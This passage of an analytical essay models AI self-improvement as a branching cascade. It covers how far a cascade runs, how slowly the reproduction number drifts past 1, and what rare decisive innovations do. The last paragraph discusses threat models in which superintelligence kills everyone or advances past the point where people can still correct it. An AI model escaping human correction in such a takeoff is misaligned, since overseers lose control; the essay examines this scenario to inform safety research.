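A fixed supply of computing power would also be a ceiling of this kind. But the supply is growing, and more computing power might raise R. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares extra computers to extra uranium. An AI that is improving itself slowly could become supercritical on more hardware, because each improvement to its code would then apply to more computing. In the basic version of Burtsev's model, extra computing speeds up research but does not move the threshold. The two accounts differ on whether more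 hardware lets each improvement lead to more successors or only makes the successors arrive sooner. An experiment could measure this difference.

Harder problems are the most plausible restraint in the long run. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit. Smartphone sales grew explosively until the market was saturated, and an invasive species spreads until it fills the available territory. But these limits can lie far beyond the point where growth first becomes explosive.

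A simple model shows how far a cascade might go. Suppose a research paradigm offers a million possible improvements, researchers can make each one only once, and R falls in proportion to the share that remains. A cascade that takes hold at a starting value of R₀ ends after using up a share z of the improvements, where

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z).

The same equation gives the chance that a Poisson cascade never dies out. If R₀ is 1.045, the cascade uses about 8.5% of the improvements and leaves R at 0.956. If R₀ is 2, it uses 80% and leaves R at 0.41. In both cases, using up improvements lowers R below 1 and turns a runaway into a burst, but R ends close to 1 only in the first.

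R then recovers only if new opportunities appear, perhaps from better hardware or other fields. If they appear slowly, R climbs back past 1 and another burst follows. This would be self-organization with larger swings than in the self-organized branching process. If AI itself creates new opportunities faster than it uses them up, R keeps rising instead.

Regulation resembles the precautions in Bouchaud's example of an epidemic. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at certain capability levels. A monthly limit would cap the rate of progress. A pause imposed from outside would stop a cascade, but R could be just as high when research resumed. Neither measure would raise R in a quiet period.

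None of these candidates has been shown to hold R at 1. The best case for self-organization combines the exhaustion of opportunities with their slow renewal, so the key quantity to measure is how quickly new opportunities appear compared with how quickly AI uses them.

### Four ways R could behave

| R over time | What an observer would see | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Settled below 1, for example at 0.9 | Cascades averaging ten improvements, with about one in 200 exceeding 200 | As long as R stays there, though few cascades last 30 generations |
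| Held at 1 by feedback | Cascades of every size up to the limits of the system | Indefinitely, with new record sizes from time to time |
| Drifting upward through 1 | Mostly small cascades, then a few large ones, then one that does not stop | Bursts during the passage, then growth until an outside limit |
| Rising and falling as paradigms open and close | Surges separated by slower periods | Each surge lasts until the paradigm's easy improvements run out |

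If R settles below 1, AI still multiplies the results of other research, tenfold at R = 0.9. Progress then depends on seeds from people, new hardware and other fields, and it slows if those seeds become scarce.

An observer would need about 50 completed cascades to distinguish this case from R = 1. At the critical point, about one cascade in 18 exceeds 200 events, so a run of 50 with none that large would happen only about 6% of the time. A record of a few years of AI research might contain far fewer than 50 separate cascades.

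If feedback holds R at 1, a long run of harmless bursts is not reassuring, because one much larger than any before would eventually follow. The chance that a burst reaches size S falls as 1/√S, so the size of the largest burst typically grows with the square of the number of bursts. The largest of the first 100 would typically contain about 6,000 events, and the largest of the first 1,000 about 600,000, unless the system is too small for bursts that large.

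Changing paradigms could also produce irregular surges, as in Burtsev's episodes. The timing of a surge would depend on when a new paradigm appears, and its size on how much progress that paradigm allows. If large surges regularly followed new architectures or training methods, that would favour this explanation over feedback at R = 1. Paradigm changes also blur the difference between a burst and a runaway. When growth stops because a paradigm is exhausted, it has ended by itself only if we count the paradigm as part of the system. Otherwise, it has met an outside limit.

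### A slow drift through the critical point

If R drifts upward, it has to exceed 1 by some margin before a cascade is likely to last. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose R rises by δ with each new seed. After n seeds beyond the critical point, R is 1 + nδ, and the next Poisson cascade has a chance of about 2nδ of never dying out. Adding up these chances gives

2δ(1 + 2 + … + n) ≈ δn².

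This is the expected number of lasting cascades so far. It reaches one when n = 1/√δ, and R then exceeds 1 by √δ.

| Rise in R per seed, δ | Seeds after R passes 1 | R at that point | Generations for a lasting cascade to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 | 1.14 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 22 | 1.045 | 16 |
| 0.0002 | 71 | 1.014 | 49 |

The exact point at which a lasting cascade begins is random. For δ = 0.002, one has begun by R = 1.045 in about 63% of cases, and the average starting point is about R = 1.04. In Bouchaud's sandpile, R rises somewhat further past 1 at the same δ, because he sets the chance of a landslide at R − 1, half the Poisson value.

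An observer would have little warning of runaway growth. With δ = 0.002, R takes 50 seeds to rise from 0.9 to 1. On average, only about two of those seeds start cascades of 100 events or more, and the chance of even one cascade above 1,000 is about one in four. Suppose a seed arrived every month and a generation took one day, far faster than in current AI research. The observer would see mostly small cascades for about four years as R rose from 0.9 to 1, and for perhaps two years after that. Activity would then double every 16 days.

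The calculation treats R as fixed during each cascade. At R = 1.045, a cascade takes roughly 22 generations to become established. If a seed arrives every 20 generations, R hardly changes in that time. But if one arrives every generation, R rises by another 0.045, so lasting cascades can begin earlier than calculated.

What happens next depends on limits such as the minimum cycle time that Ord describes. An observer could mistake the start of a runaway for ordinary acceleration. Near the threshold, small differences in R lead to very different futures, and Ord considers existing measures of AI capability too rough to distinguish them.

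### Many seeds and a few decisive innovations

AI research has many projects under way at once, so the drift calculation, which uses isolated seeds, may not describe it well. Many overlapping cascades add up to fairly smooth activity, as the earlier comparison of seeding rates showed.

When seeds are plentiful, the start of a runaway also no longer depends on luck. At R = 1.05, if a seed arrived only once every few years, a lasting cascade could take decades to start. With 1,000 seeds per generation, about 94 lasting cascades start in every generation. Total activity then accelerates smoothly as R passes 1, without a dramatic first event. Smooth progress can therefore occur both when R is stable below 1 and in the early stages of a runaway.

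A few decisive innovations can make progress uneven again. A system with 100 seeds per generation and R = 0.9 averages 1,000 improvements per generation. If one improvement in 100,000 leads directly to 3,000 others, such an improvement appears about once in 100 generations. Activity then jumps from 1,000 to 4,000 improvements per generation, and the excess shrinks by about a tenth each generation. The surge adds about 30,000 improvements in total, although these rare innovations raise the overall R only to 0.93.

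An innovation can also be decisive in itself, without triggering others. Suppose 1,000 small improvements a year each raise efficiency by 0.1%. Together they multiply efficiency by about 2.7, and random variation in their number changes this by only about 3%. A single innovation that triples efficiency would stand out.

In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, two innovations accounted for most of the measured gain in efficiency, which suggests that decisive innovations matter in AI. But the benefits of the Transformer grew with computing power over many years, which fits Hanson's point that large ideas need time and smaller complementary ideas. Visible bursts therefore require decisive innovations whose benefits arrive quickly, and even such a burst would not show whether R was near 1.

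### When a finite burst matters as much as a runaway

A landslide leaves a sandpile less steep, but the improvements from a burst of AI research remain after activity falls. Repeated bursts would therefore move AI forward in steps, and their effect on society would depend on how large and how fast each step is.

Whether a cascade looks like a burst depends heavily on the length of a generation. In the earlier paradigm with a million possible improvements, if R starts at 1.045, a lasting cascade produces about 85,000 improvements before it dies out, and about nine tenths of them fall within 130 generations. Those generations take 65 years if each lasts six months, which few people would call a burst, but only two and a half years if each lasts a week. If researchers normally made 1,000 improvements a year, most of a century's progress would arrive in those two and a half years.

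Even a simple increase in speed could be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense. Safety research and public debate might not keep up. A burst could also end at many different levels of capability. Ord's possible limits include the available training data, the best neural network and the best silicon chip. Any of these might stop progress well below the ultimate limits of intelligence but far above human ability.

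Yudkowsky and Soares believe superintelligence would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly, so a burst that passed human ability and then stopped would not reassure them. They see the possibility of a fast takeoff mainly as a reason to act early. Those who think people could learn to control such systems have more reason to care whether progress comes in bursts or runs away, because a pause between bursts would give people time to study one generation of AI before the next arrived. The pause would help only if the burst before it ended while people could still correct the AI it had produced.
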